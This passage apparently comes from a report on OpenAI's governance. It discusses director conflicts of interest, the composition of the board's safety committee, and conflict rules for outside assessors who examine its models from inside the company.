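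OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. But it does not require anyone to disclose a stake or recuse themselves. It also doesn't clearly cover what Altman does as chief executive before a question reaches the directors, such as setting a release date or deciding how many people will test a model.

The safety committee has fewer known business ties than the full board. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of those six, D'Angelo, was among the committee's four members from September 2024. Moving safety decisions to this committee therefore removes many of the known conflicts, as long as Altman and his staff bring it the important decisions.

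OpenAI has conflict rules for some of the outsiders who check its safety work. In November 2026 it began letting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has not published similar requirements for the executives and directors who decide how to respond to the assessors' findings.
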